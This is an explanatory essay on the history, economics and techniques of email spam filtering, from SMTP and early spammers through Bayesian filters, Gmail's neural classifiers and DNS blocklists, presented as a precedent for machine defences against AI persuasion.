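# Email spam filtering as a precedent for using machines to defend people against AI persuasion

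## Why could spammers outpace readers, and what does it mean to delegate the defence?

Email spam is unsolicited bulk email from senders who have no relationship with the recipients. Most email users now have a filter, software that screens each message first and either rejects it, puts it in a junk folder or delivers it to the inbox. Spammers and filter developers have been adapting to each other for about three decades. This history is newly useful now that language models can write persuasive messages in any quantity, because it is a long and well-documented case of people using a machine to screen what strangers want them to buy or believe.

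Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, a survey of the field, defines spam as unwanted email that is sent indiscriminately. By this definition, a fraudster who writes one letter to one chosen victim is not a spammer, but a program that pastes a million different names into the same letter is still producing spam. People mostly agree on which messages are spam, though they disagree substantially about perhaps 3% of them. Cormack also points out that spam has to carry a payload, the part that the sender needs the receiver to act on. The payload may be an advertisement, the bait for a fraud, a malicious program or the promotion of a cause, so persuasion in the ordinary sense was part of spam early on.

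### How email reaches a mailbox

Email is a push system. The sender decides when and how many messages arrive, and the receiver's computer has to be ready for all of them. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) set out rules for the handover, and later versions of the protocol still carry email today. The sending computer opens a connection and identifies itself with the command HELO and a name. MAIL FROM gives a return address. RCPT TO names a recipient and can be repeated any number of times. DATA signals that the message text follows. After each command, the receiving computer replies with a numeric code, such as 250 for acceptance or 550 if there is no such mailbox.

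Nothing in this exchange checks whether the name or the return address is genuine. The sender also writes the "From" line that the reader sees, because it is part of the message text. Two other features made sense in 1982 and later suited bulk mailers well. A sender could transmit a message once for many recipients at the same host, which Postel encouraged, and a host could agree to relay mail for another host that had no direct route to the destination.

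Templeton (2003), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Spam*, insists that the internet's early users wanted very cheap mail that let anybody write to anybody, anonymously and uninvited, and that these features were "not bugs". But Postel (1975) had already described a weakness of open networks in *On the Junk Mail Problem*, a short memo about traffic between machines. A host on the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, could not selectively refuse messages, so it had to read everything to get the ones it wanted. The worry then was that a malfunctioning computer would flood its neighbours and use up their processor time. Twenty years later, human readers were in much the same position, having to go through unwanted mail to find the messages they wanted.

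### From typed addresses to Floodgate

The earliest documented email spam went out over the ARPANET on 3 May 1978. Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker DEC, wanted to invite people on the American West Coast to see a new machine. According to Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, Thuerk and an engineer, Carl Gartley, spent a few days on the wording, and the addresses had to be typed in from a printed directory. The mail program accepted 320 addresses and put the rest in the body of the message, so the pair had to resend it to the people it had missed. CJR's *And that's the way it was* (2013) repeats the usual figure of 393 recipients in total. The agency that ran the network complained to Thuerk's boss, and Templeton credits the network's well-known ban on such use for the quiet years that followed.

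When it took several days' work to reach about 400 people, readers didn't need a filter. Automation let senders reach many more people for the same work. In 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two immigration lawyers, advertised on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups separate from email. According to Techdirt, they hired a programmer whose script posted the advertisement to 5,500 groups one by one. Usenet allowed a single posting to appear in many groups at once, so that each reader would see it only once. Because the script posted a separate copy to each group, readers saw the advertisement again in every group they followed.

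Users again fought back by complaining. Tens of thousands of complaints crashed the machine of the lawyers' access provider, which then cut the lawyers off, according to Garfinkel's 1996 *Wired* article *Spam King!*. Garfinkel's main subject, Jeff Slaton, who called his business Spam King, had read Canter and Siegel's book and was much harder to shame. His first mass posting drew more than 1,300 complaints over a weekend and lost him his account. He opened another, lost that one too, and ended up asking customers to lend him theirs. When opponents published his home telephone number, he treated it as free advertising. Social punishment had very little effect on Slaton, although it had worked on an earlier marketer with a boss and a reputation to protect.

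By 1997 anyone could buy software for sending bulk email. Salon's *Spam bombers* (1997) interviewed Neil Albala, who wrote Floodgate, one of the first bulk-mail programs on general sale. Floodgate pulled addresses out of downloaded classified advertisements, forum messages and member directories, removed the duplicates and built mailing lists. Floodgate's *Bulk Email For Profit* (1997), an advertisement circulated by email, offered the program and a mass mailer for $349.95, with millions of addresses on a CD for another $100. The mailer could forge the technical header that records where a message came from. Other programs exploited the relay feature of mail servers. Salon reported that Stealth Mass Mailer let a spammer send through any mail server on the internet without an account there.

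### Two forms of rate asymmetry

A sender has a rate asymmetry over receivers when it can produce messages faster than they can judge them, or change tactics faster than they can learn. These are separate advantages, and a defence can remove one without removing the other.

Volume is the easier factor to quantify. Suppose a spammer writes to a million people and each spends one second recognising and deleting the message. Together they spend about 278 hours, or roughly seven working weeks. Sending the messages costs the spammer between a few dollars and a few hundred. Slaton charged $425 a mailing and advertised a reach of six million addresses, which comes to about $71 per million. If all six million people had spent their one second, his customers would have paid around 25 cents for each hour of other people's time they used up. Floodgate was advertised as sending 50,000 letters in one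 to two hours, so a million would have kept a home computer busy for 20 to 40 hours, mostly unattended.

An extra recipient costs the sender almost nothing, so the sender has no reason to choose recipients carefully. Slaton told Garfinkel that six million addresses were as cost-effective as one million, "so why bother being selective?" Recipients bore part of the expense of what one critic called "postage-due marketing", because many people then paid by the hour to be online while the junk downloaded.

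One second is also a generous assumption. Cormack notes that some spam looks legitimate enough that readers have to open it and think about it, and that people who sort a crowded inbox by hand overlook real messages. A sender can keep going if perhaps one recipient in ten thousand, or fewer, responds.

Spammers could also outpace readers by adapting. By 1997 popular mail programs let users write their own rules for rejecting mail. In principle this dealt with volume, since a rule can reject a million messages as easily as one. It failed, as the software engineer Ron Guilmette told Salon, because spammers changed their addresses and wording so quickly that keeping the rules current took longer than deleting the messages by hand. Each time a spammer rewrites a letter, every recipient has to notice the change separately.

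Senders also get better feedback than readers. Floodgate advised customers to "test and rewrite" until a letter sold. A mailing to 50,000 people is a fairly large experiment, and a single sender sees the result within days. Each recipient sees only one message and learns almost nothing about the campaign behind it.

Scott Mueller, a systems administrator who was campaigning for a law against spam, told Salon that blocking software could never keep up "unless we have true artificial intelligence". He was too pessimistic. By 2008 Cormack described filters as "remarkably effective", though they used statistical methods that fell far short of true artificial intelligence. Guilmette's plan was closer to what happened. He wanted a program on the mail server that kept updating its list of offenders from a central database. To supply the database, he scattered decoy addresses around the internet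 for spammers to harvest.

### Manipulators, mind-readers and hired help

*Animal signals* (Krebs and Dawkins, 1984) had already described a similar contest in animal communication. Receivers evolve to read minds, in the limited sense of predicting what another animal will do next, while senders evolve to manipulate receivers into acting in the sender's interest. In their account, mind-reading makes manipulation possible, because a sender can exploit the cues a receiver responds to. Email readers also rely on cues, such as a colleague's name or a notice about a security update, and spammers forge them.

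How signals then evolve depends on whether senders and receivers want the same thing. Noble, in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, summarises the prediction that when their interests conflict, manipulative senders and sceptical receivers push each other into an arms race, and signals take more and more resources to produce. When their interests coincide, the prediction is that signals can shrink to "conspiratorial whispers" that take few resources. An encyclopedia entry by Hurd describes the receiver's side of the race as growing "sales resistance".

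Spam fits only part of this. Spammers and readers have conflicting interests, and readers show sales resistance, but each message never had to become costly because a spammer who met more resistance could send more messages.

Dawkins and Krebs also argue, in *Arms races between and within species*, that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. They call this the life-dinner principle, because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. With email, the spammer is in the rabbit's position. A spammer whose messages stop working has no income, whereas a reader who is slow to spot one loses only a second or two. On this reasoning, readers left to themselves should fall behind, even though they far outnumber spammers.

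Delegated defence means handing the first judgement of incoming messages to a machine that acts for the receiver. Evolution improves receivers over generations, and individuals learn from their own mistakes, but a shared filter can improve from everyone's mistakes. Templeton describes early collaborative filters in which the first "poor souls" to get a spam reported it to a central server, which then blocked it for the rest. Delegation also combines many small incentives. Saving a second matters little to one reader, but a company that screens mail for millions of customers depends on the defence for its income.

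A spammer's message must now get past the filter and then still work on a person, and these aims can conflict. Cormack observes that the misspelt words and noisy images that get spam past a filter often obviously give it away to a human. But Krebs and Dawkins's point about keys also applies to the filter. It responds to mail in regular ways, which a spammer can probe. When a server accepts a test message, the spammer learns something about its filter.

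And the receiver gives something up, because a person who delegates no longer sees what the machine has turned away.

### Where a message can stop, and how a filter can be wrong

A spam message has to get through several stages before its sender gains anything. The receiving server may refuse it during the exchange of commands. If the server accepts it, the filter may put it in the junk folder, which Cormack describes as irregularly or never read. If it reaches the inbox, the recipient may delete it unopened, or read it and do nothing. The sender benefits only if the recipient clicks, pays or replies.

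If a filter stops 99 of every 100 messages that used to get through, a spammer can reach as many readers as before by sending a hundred times as many messages. That increase would ruin a business that pays postage, but a spammer may be able to afford it. A filter's success rate therefore doesn't show by itself that the spammer has been beaten.

Filters can make two kinds of error: false negatives, where spam reaches the inbox, and false positives, where a wanted message is treated as spam. Most filters give each message a score, for example from 0 (certainly wanted) to 1 (certainly spam), and compare it with a threshold. A message that scores 0.97 goes to the junk folder if the threshold is 0.95 but reaches the inbox if it is 0.99. Raising the threshold lets through more wanted mail but also more spam, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a filter that is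 better at distinguishing spam from wanted mail.

A false negative, which is spam that the filter lets through, usually annoys the reader only briefly, and the reader sees it. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks. It may be trivial or may be a job offer, and the recipient often doesn't know it exists. Templeton recalls a notorious case in which the internet provider AOL blocked acceptance letters from Harvard because the university had sent them in bulk. According to Cormack, the harm depends on how important and urgent the message is and whether the recipient will get the news some other way. A fair assessment would compare these losses with the mail people lose when they sort it themselves.

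### From spam to AI persuasion

Several features of spam plausibly made it suitable for delegating the defence to machines. Spammers sent near-copies to enormous numbers of people, so one recipient's report could protect the others. Each message had to carry a payload, which gave the filter something to look for. Most people could recognise spam at a glance, and by clicking a "report spam" button they labelled examples for filters to learn from. All of a person's mail also came in through a server where a filter could run.

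A defender may well not have any of this against an AI system that persuades one person over several weeks, in a chat window that the system's operator controls. The defender also may not need all of it. Whether email is a useful precedent therefore depends on which conditions let delegation work there and whether they hold for AI persuasion.

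## How does a filter recognise spam from its content?

A content filter looks for features that are common in spam and rare in wanted mail. The simplest feature is a single word. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reported that looking only for the word "click" would catch 79.7% of the spam he had collected, while flagging 1.2% of his wanted mail. This check takes one line of code. Most of the later effort went into catching the remaining fifth of spam and flagging less wanted mail.

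### Hand-written rules

Graham began by adding more rules to catch features that spam often had, such as the opening "Dear Friend" or a subject line in capitals ending in a row of exclamation marks. After about six months he found that the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and that stricter rules filtered out more wanted mail.

Commercial rule sets had the same trouble. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) tested the 58 keyword patterns that came with Microsoft's Outlook 2000. One pattern looked for ",000", "!!" and "$" together in the body of a message. The test mail was 481 spam messages and 618 wanted ones that one of the researchers had received. The original patterns, which distinguished capitals from small letters, caught 39% of the spam. Ignoring case raised this to 53%,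 but the patterns then also flagged about 13 of the 618 wanted messages, or 2%. The comparison with Graham's one word is rough because the two mail collections differ, but his word caught a larger share of the spam and flagged a smaller share of the wanted mail.

Rules can also go wrong in ways their author couldn't have foreseen. Cormack once received a flood of bounced messages because a spammer had forged his address. He wrote a rule to block any message that quoted a "From" line with his address but without his name, since mail he had really sent would contain both. The rule worked very well, but it also blocked an embassy's reply about a visa application, because the embassy had quoted his inquiry and, for some reason, removed his name.

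Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, argued more generally against rules, since most users lack the skill to write good ones or keep them current. Logical rules also give only a yes or a no, without showing how strong the evidence is. A filter needs that information because mistaking a legitimate message for spam does more harm than letting spam through, so it should act only when the evidence is strong.

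### Adding up weak evidence

SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, still used hand-written rules, but no single rule was decisive. Each rule has a score, positive if a match suggests spam and negative if it suggests wanted mail. The filter adds up the scores of the matching rules and treats the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5.0. By 2008 the standard package had about 800 rules. One of them looks for "Million" followed within 40 characters by "United States Dollars" or "USD", which is typical of frauds that promise a share of a deposed leader's fortune.

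Cormack gives the full score sheet for one message, whose link imitated Western Union's name by using two v's for the W:

| What the rule found | Points |
|---|---|
| No real name in the "From" line | 1.0 |
| A link to a .biz domain | 2.0 |
| A link on one blocklist of advertised domains | 4.1 |
| The same link on another such blocklist | 3.0 |
| No "To" or "Cc" line | 0.1 |
| Word statistics that put the chance of spam at 52% | 0.0 |
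| **Total** | **10.2** |

The message got seven of its ten points because its link was on blocklists. Without them it would have scored 3.1 and reached the inbox. The sender couldn't leave the link out, because the purpose of the message was to deliver it.

Software came to set the scores for the rules people wrote. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, about 15 volunteers sort their own mail by hand, producing a collection of roughly a million messages. A program then searches for the scores that classify as many of these messages as possible correctly. One published set of scores came from a perceptron, a simple learning algorithm that adjusts its weights whenever it gets an example wrong. Apache SpamAssassin's file of those scores gives a target of roughly one wanted message in 2,500 wrongly marked as spam at the 5.0 threshold.

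Apache SpamAssassin's manual, *Mail SpamAssassin Conf*, describes a threshold of 5.0 as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user. It suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider, and 15.0 or more for anyone who insists on deleting mail automatically.

This design has some weaknesses. Rescoring the rules takes so much work that the project seldom does it, while spam changes all the time. The rules are public, so spammers can install the filter and test their messages on it. Graham objected that nobody, including the filter's developer, knows what a "score" means, so it is unclear how many points a message should get for containing the word "sex". He preferred to calculate a probability from the mail itself.

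### Turning word counts into a probability

Given a pile of spam and a pile of wanted mail, a program can easily count how often a word occurs in each. A filter needs the reverse: given the words in a new message, how likely is it to be spam? Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(spam | words) = P(words | spam) × P(spam) / P(words)

The vertical bar means "given". P(spam) is the base rate, the share of all incoming mail that is spam. P(words | spam) is hard to measure directly because hardly any exact combination of words occurs often enough to give a reliable estimate. A "naive" Bayesian filter therefore assumes that words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail, which lets it multiply the frequencies of the separate words.

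A naive filter wrongly assumes that words occur independently of one another. Cormack points out that a message containing "sildenafil", the generic name for Viagra, is far more likely than others to contain "Viagra" as well, so the filter counts nearly the same evidence twice. The probabilities it produces can therefore be far from accurate. But a filter only has to separate spam from legitimate mail, and naive filters do that reasonably well.

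Sahami and colleagues, at Stanford and Microsoft, were among the first to apply this method to junk mail. Their program used the words in a message, about 35 phrases such as "be over 21", and about 20 other properties, including the time of arrival, since most junk was sent at night. It kept the 500 features that best distinguished junk from legitimate mail, and flagged a message only if it calculated a probability above 99.9% that the message was junk.

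Androutsopoulos and colleagues explain that if losing a wanted message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through, the best threshold is λ / (1 + λ). A threshold of 0.999 corresponds to a λ of 999, so one lost message counts as much as 999 spam messages in the inbox, which is reasonable for a filter that deletes what it catches. If the filter instead returned the message and asked the sender to resend it to a private address, a λ of 9 would be more sensible, and the threshold would drop to 0.9.

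In a test on 251 messages, Sahami and colleagues' filter caught 98.3% of the junk and lost no wanted mail. But the wanted messages in that test included only mail that people had chosen to keep, not mail they had read once and deleted. So the researchers also ran the filter on all the mail one user received in a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 wanted ones, or 1.7%. One of the three was spam that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories about hype in the search-engine business. Sahami and colleagues concluded that the filter was practical for commercial use, but Cormack thought from the same figures that its error rate was too high for it to be useful.

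### Graham's filter, step by step

Graham built his filter in 2002 without knowing about the earlier research. It works as follows.

1. Collect about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones. Split each message into tokens, which are strings of letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs. Include the technical headers and the formatting code as well as the visible text.
2. Count how often each token occurs in each pile, and double the count for wanted mail.
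3. Work out a spam probability for each token. If it occurs b times in B spam messages and g times in G wanted ones, then p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G), with each ratio capped at 1. Skip tokens whose counts add up to less than five after the doubling, and keep every probability between 0.01 and 0.99.
4. When a new message arrives, pick the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are farthest from 0.5. A token that the filter has no figure for gets 0.4, on the grounds that spammers' vocabulary is all too familiar.
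5. Combine the fifteen probabilities, and treat the message as spam if the result is above 0.9.

The formula for the last step is:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

The doubling in step 2 makes the filter less likely to block wanted mail. Suppose a word occurs 40 times in the spam and 10 times in the wanted mail. Its spam probability would be 0.80 without the doubling, but is 0.67 with it. The limits in step 3 prevent any single word from deciding the result on its own. If a word that had so far occurred only in spam got a probability of exactly 1, the second product in the formula would be zero, and the filter would classify the message as spam whatever other words it contained.

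In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. For a message with both words and no other evidence, the spam probabilities multiply to 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603, and the probabilities that the message is legitimate multiply to 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives the message's spam probability, 0.9603 / 0.9606, or 99.97%. The calculation may be easier to follow in odds, where 0.97 is about 32 to 1 and 0.99 is 99 to 1. The odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply, which gives about 3,200 to 1.

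The filter also counts innocent words, which lower a message's spam probability. One unusual spam message contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each with a spam probability of 0.99, but also "shortest" and "mandatory" at about 0.05 and "sorry" at 0.08. Combined with nine other tokens, these gave the message a probability of 0.9027, just enough to flag it. Most messages were nowhere near the threshold, so Graham thought its exact position hardly mattered.

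Counting also turned up evidence that he would never have thought of. "ff0000", the code for bright red text, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. "Describe" didn't occur in any of his 4,000 spam messages. None contained "Lisp", the programming language he used, so for mail addressed to him the word worked almost like a password.

The formula leaves out the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are spam. In Graham's mail this share varied so much from hour to hour that he assumed even odds before looking at the words. He noted that a filter should include the base rate where spam is consistently very common or very rare. For any detector, the same evidence gives a lower probability when the thing it looks for is rare. If only one message in a thousand were spam, the same two words would bring the odds to about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76% instead of 99.97%,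 and a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would send the message to the inbox.

### One method, two very different results

Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin had also published a Bayesian filter in 1998, which caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Graham's caught 99.5% with under 0.03%. Graham remarked in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) that the two results could lead to opposite conclusions about whether filtering was an acceptable solution. Someone who gets 50 wanted messages a day would lose about four a week with Pantel and Lin's filter, and at most one about every ten weeks with Graham's.

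Graham didn't rerun the older experiment, but after reading the paper he suggested five reasons for the gap. Pantel and Lin trained their filter on only 160 spam messages and 466 wanted ones, so it was probably still improving when they measured it. They ignored the headers, which he thought was the most important difference. They reduced words to their stems, so that "mailing" and "mailed" both became "mail", which discarded information. They used every word in a message, where he used fifteen, so the ordinary words in a long, chatty spam message could dilute the evidence that it was spam. They also didn't bias the calculation against false positives.

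Most of these are decisions about what to count, and both filters used the same theorem. This is one reason to be wary of judging "Bayesian filtering", or any other class of detector, by a single implementation.

Graham's figures also need some care, because he trained and tested the filter on his own mail, and few people's mail is as distinctive as a Lisp programmer's. His "under 0.03%" meant no errors in about 4,000 wanted messages, which by the usual statistical rule of thumb is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.075%. Errors appeared with more use. In the month to 10 January 2003, four of about 1,750 spam messages got through, and over a longer period he counted five false positives in about 7,740 wanted messages, or 0.06%. He didn't trust that figure either, partly because the sample was so small.

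Three of the five arrived in that same month. Two were newsletters from companies that had just switched to commercial bulk mailers. The third, which Graham called a bad one, came from a person in Egypt who had written entirely in capitals. An improvement to the filter had caused this error. Graham had begun to treat "FREE" and "free" as different tokens, and to record where a token occurred, because "free" had a spam probability of 98% in a subject line and only 65% in the body. These changes raised the number of tokens from about 23,000 to 187,000 and made the filter more discriminating, but they also made an innocent message in capitals look like a fraudster's.

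### Better learners and smaller pieces of text

Between 2005 and 2007 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research evaluations, tested filters on long streams of real mail in order of arrival. Cormack, who helped design the tests, summarises each filter's results as the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wanted message a higher spam score than a randomly chosen spam message. On 49,086 messages sent to one anonymous person, that chance was 0.80% for SpamAssassin's hand-written rules, 0.15% for its Bayesian component and 0.06% for the two together.

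Keeping the rules as a supplement didn't always help. On a public collection built around mail from executives of the energy company Enron, the learned component alone put 0.059% of pairs in the wrong order, and adding the rules raised this to 0.345%.

By then newer methods were overtaking the Bayesian filters. Logistic regression drops the assumption that words are independent and learns a weight for each feature, so it can split the weight between two words that always occur together. Other filters replaced words with overlapping strings of four characters, so that "mortgage" becomes "mort", "ortg", "rtga", "tgag" and "gage". If a spammer writes "mortgaqe" instead, three of the five strings stay the same. On the Enron collection, a filter of this kind put 0.008% of pairs in the wrong order, about a seventh of the figure for SpamAssassin's Bayesian component.

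Data compression worked nearly as well, which surprised people in the field. A compression program shortens a text by predicting what comes next, and it does best on text that resembles what it has already processed. The filter therefore keeps one model of spam and one of wanted mail, and classifies a new message by which model compresses it more. One version, using a compression method that Cormack had co-invented, put 0.013% of pairs in the wrong order. The best result, 0.007%, came from combining the outputs of 51 filters. Even a simple vote among them beat the best single filter, evidently because different methods made different mistakes.

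Cormack estimated that a good learning filter in laboratory tests missed about 2% of spam and flagged about 0.2% of wanted mail as spam.

### Learning from the "report spam" button

All these methods need training labels, which are human judgements of whether particular messages are spam. Graham proposed that every mail program should have two delete buttons, an ordinary one and one for "delete as spam". People would then label their mail as they cleared it out, with no extra work, and each person's filter would learn that person's definition of spam.

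In online learning, the filter updates itself after every labelled message. For a Bayesian filter this only means adding one to the relevant counts, and if the user corrects a mistake the program can subtract it again. With logistic regression the program adjusts the weight of every feature in the message:

new weight = old weight + δ × (label − p)

Here the label is 1 for spam and 0 for wanted mail, p is the probability of spam the filter gave the message, and δ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the filter gave a wanted message a probability of 0.02, the message's weights barely change. If it gave the message 0.95 and the user moved it out of the junk folder, they all fall by nearly δ. The filter doesn't need to store old mail or retrain from scratch. When spammers began to disguise words by swapping letters for digits, Graham's filter soon treated the disguised spelling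 as stronger evidence of spam than the original word, since almost nobody else wrote it that way.

In a collaborative filter, one person's report protects the other users. The system can store a fingerprint of each reported message and compare new messages with it. Ideally, only the first of n copies gets through, so the false negative rate is 1/n. Real systems miss more spam. Spammers change each copy slightly, so the fingerprint has to match near-copies without matching unrelated mail. They can also send thousands of messages in the few minutes before anyone reports the first.

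The labels people give messages are fairly good but not perfect. When one researcher carefully sorted the same 1,900 messages twice, he labelled three of them differently the second time. Hotmail users who classified a random selection of their own mail got about 3% wrong. In a web experiment, volunteers made 357,380 judgements about other people's messages and disagreed with one another about 10% of the time. People seem to be better at labelling their own mail, presumably because they know what they signed up for and who their friends are.

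Filters do noticeably worse when labels are scarce or come from somebody else. At TREC, performance fell when labels arrived late, and fell sharply when filters got them for only some of the recipients. A separate competition in 2006 tested whether filters could learn from one source of mail and then work on other people's, with no feedback from them. In one of its two tasks, the best official entry ranked about 5% of pairs of spam and legitimate messages in the wrong order, hundreds of times the rate of the best filters on the Enron collection. Part of that gap comes from the competition's format, which hid the actual words and left out rare ones. But a good deal of a filter's accuracy clearly depends on a steady supply of recent judgements from the people it protects.

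### Neural networks in Gmail

Large providers later added neural networks, which learn useful combinations of features from the data instead of relying on an engineer to choose them. Kumaran (2019), a Gmail product manager, announced in the post *Spam does not bring us joy* that new filters built with TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning software, were blocking about 100 million additional spam messages a day. That is roughly one message every two weeks for each of Gmail's 1.5 billion monthly users at the time. Google said its existing filter already stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

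The extra spam caught was of kinds that word counts handle badly. Some messages put their text in an image or hid content in the formatting. Others came from newly created domains that mixed a little spam into ordinary traffic. The new filters supplemented the older ones, and in 2019 Gmail still ran hand-written rules alongside its learned models. Kumaran also says Gmail adapts its filtering to each user, because a newsletter that one person considers spam may be a favourite of someone else. Graham made the same argument for individual filters, and a central provider now applies it.

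In 2023 Google described replacing its text vectorizer, the program that converts a message into numbers before a neural network processes it, with one called RETVec. Vectorizers that look up whole words in a fixed list have trouble with deliberate distortions, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one or an invisible character in the middle of a word. RETVec encodes the characters themselves, and its developers trained it with altered text so that a distorted word gets nearly the same numbers as the original. It works in any language and is very small, with about 200,000 adjustable parameters.

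Google reported that switching Gmail's spam classifier to RETVec improved the detection rate by 38%, cut the false positive rate by 19.4% and reduced the classifier's use of specialised processors by 83%. These figures are relative to the previous classifier, and Google gave no absolute rates. If the old classifier had wrongly marked one in 1,000 wanted messages as spam, the new one would wrongly mark about 0.8 in 1,000. Gmail's overall detection rate already exceeds 99.9%, so it can't have risen by 38%. That figure presumably refers to the text classifier alone, or to the difficult mail that remains after other layers of the system have filtered the rest.

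The classifier behind RETVec is a Transformer, the type of neural network also used in large language models. A full language model could in principle judge what the sender wants the reader to do, however the message is worded. The computation required is an obvious obstacle, because a filter has to process all the junk as well as the mail people want, and Google evidently thought the saving in computation worth announcing alongside the gains in accuracy. A provider could use filters that need less computation for the easy cases and send only the doubtful ones to a language model. But even a very capable model would still need labels or some knowledge of the recipient, because understanding a sales pitch isn't enough to tell whether this recipient asked for it.

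### Why reading the message works at all

It is a little odd that content filters work, because they can't observe how a message was sent. Androutsopoulos and colleagues point out that any respectable letter would become spam if somebody mailed it blindly to huge numbers of people. Filters work because the people who send mail this way mostly want to sell a narrow range of things, and write about them in a style that few of their recipients' friends and colleagues use.

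Graham called the message spammers' "Achilles heel" because they have to include a sales pitch, which he thought they would find hard to change. A spammer who removes everything suspicious also removes most of what makes people buy. Graham predicted that filters would eventually reduce spam to a neutral sentence, such as "Thought you should check out the following", and a link, and that few people would respond to it. Filtering could therefore do some good even when it failed to stop a message, because the message would be less persuasive.

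The spam that Graham found hardest to catch fits this account. One kind posed as a personal note from a woman inviting the reader to look at her profile on a dating site. He described this as the one sales pitch that needs no sales talk. Another kind offered contract programming from Bulgaria and used the vocabulary of his own work. Both used the language of his ordinary mail, so his word counts gave little sign that they were spam. He could still recognise them himself. He expected that closer study of the style would help with the dating messages, but doubted that even inspecting the advertised websites would expose the programming firms.

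Within months, Graham received an example of the neutral message he had predicted. The sender claimed to have finally finished a homepage and asked him to take a look, but the page advertised a pornographic site. Graham conceded that if the headers are clean and the link is new, such a message contains nothing for a content filter to detect. The filter then has to follow the link or use information about the sender.

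## How does a filter judge who sent the message?

Much of the defence against spam relies on where a message comes from and never examines its text. In 2011 Yahoo refused about 80% of its incoming mail by checking the sending address against blocklists, leaving about a fifth for slower content checks.

### Looking up an address

When one computer connects to another, the receiving computer learns the sender's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. A blocklist is a shared list of addresses from which receivers refuse mail. According to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started one in 1997 by listing addresses that had sent them spam. At first they distributed it to people who wanted to block all traffic from those addresses. Many network managers wanted to block only mail, so Rand and Vixie also published the list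 through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn names into IP addresses.

Suppose a computer at 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server that uses a list called `bad.example.com`. The server reverses the four parts of the address, adds the name of the list, and asks the DNS for `99.2.0.192.bad.example.com`. If the answer is 127.0.0.2, the address is on the list and the server typically rejects the connection. If there is no entry, the server tries the next list, and it accepts the connection if the address is on none of them. An entry can include a short explanation, which the server may pass to the sender. Some filters add points to a message's score instead of refusing it, as SpamAssassin did with the link in the fake Western Union message.

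Unlike the return address, the IP address is hard to fake. Before accepting any mail, the receiving server sends a number to the IP address the connecting computer appears to have, and that computer must acknowledge it. A computer using somebody else's address never receives the number. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, puts the risk of a wrong address at "nil" in a modern, correctly configured system.

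A blocklist's operator can also see more of a sender's activity than any single recipient can. Mail servers usually query the list for every incoming message, so the operator can use the queries to estimate how much mail each address is sending. Levine mentions a few cases where people have used the query logs this way.

A manager who uses a blocklist gives its operators some control over which mail the server accepts, and people also complain about whom the operators choose to list. Some operators have shut down a list by making it answer yes to every query, so that any server still using it would refuse everybody's mail. So that servers can detect this, every working list has to include the test address 127.0.0.2 and leave out 127.0.0.1, and servers should check both from time to time.

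### Relays and infected computers

A blocklist identifies the machine that made the connection, which may not belong to the spammer. In the 1990s spammers sent much of their mail through open relays, the unprotected mail servers that Stealth Mass Mailer exploited, so blocklist operators listed the relays themselves. This gave organisations a good reason to close their open relays, because other servers could refuse mail from their own staff.

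From 2003 spammers increasingly used botnets, networks of infected computers that a remote operator controls. Storm became one of the best known because researchers measured its spam from inside the network. A botnet of 10,000 machines has 10,000 addresses, so blocking one stops only a ten-thousandth of the mail. Most of the machines belong to ordinary people who don't know about the infection, so complaining to the owners doesn't help much either.

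The lists had to become faster, so operators began to update them within hours, and by the end of each day they had listed about 90% of the infected machines. Levine notes that a list of spam sources might change every few minutes. If an infected computer sends 1,000 messages an hour and is listed after three hours, servers that use the list will have accepted at most 3,000 of its messages and will refuse the rest. If listing took a day, they could accept up to 24,000. The spammer can still continue when lists are fast, but has to keep infecting new computers.

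Another kind of list contains the address ranges that internet providers assign to home customers. Home users normally send mail through their provider's server, so a home computer that contacts a distant mail server directly is suspicious from its first message, even if it has never sent spam. The ranges change slowly enough that daily updates are sufficient. The filter does have to check the route each message took, since mail sent normally through a provider's server can also start at a home address.

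### Webmail accounts and the price of a CAPTCHA

Spammers could get around all these lists by sending from accounts at large webmail services, because a server that blocked Yahoo or Gmail would lose a lot of wanted mail. Only the webmail provider could tell which of its accounts belonged to spammers, so it took on much of the work of stopping them.

Programs could open such accounts by the thousand. Providers tried to prevent this with CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that people could read but software at the time mostly couldn't. Spammers responded by paying people to solve them, through services that charged about $1 per thousand.

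That is a tenth of a cent per account. If an account sends 100 messages before the provider closes it, the puzzles for a million messages cost $10, well below the about $71 per million that Jeff Slaton charged customers in the 1990s. If the provider closes it after ten messages, the puzzles cost $100. A CAPTCHA alone was a weak barrier, but a provider that detected abuse quickly could make the spammer pay for more accounts.

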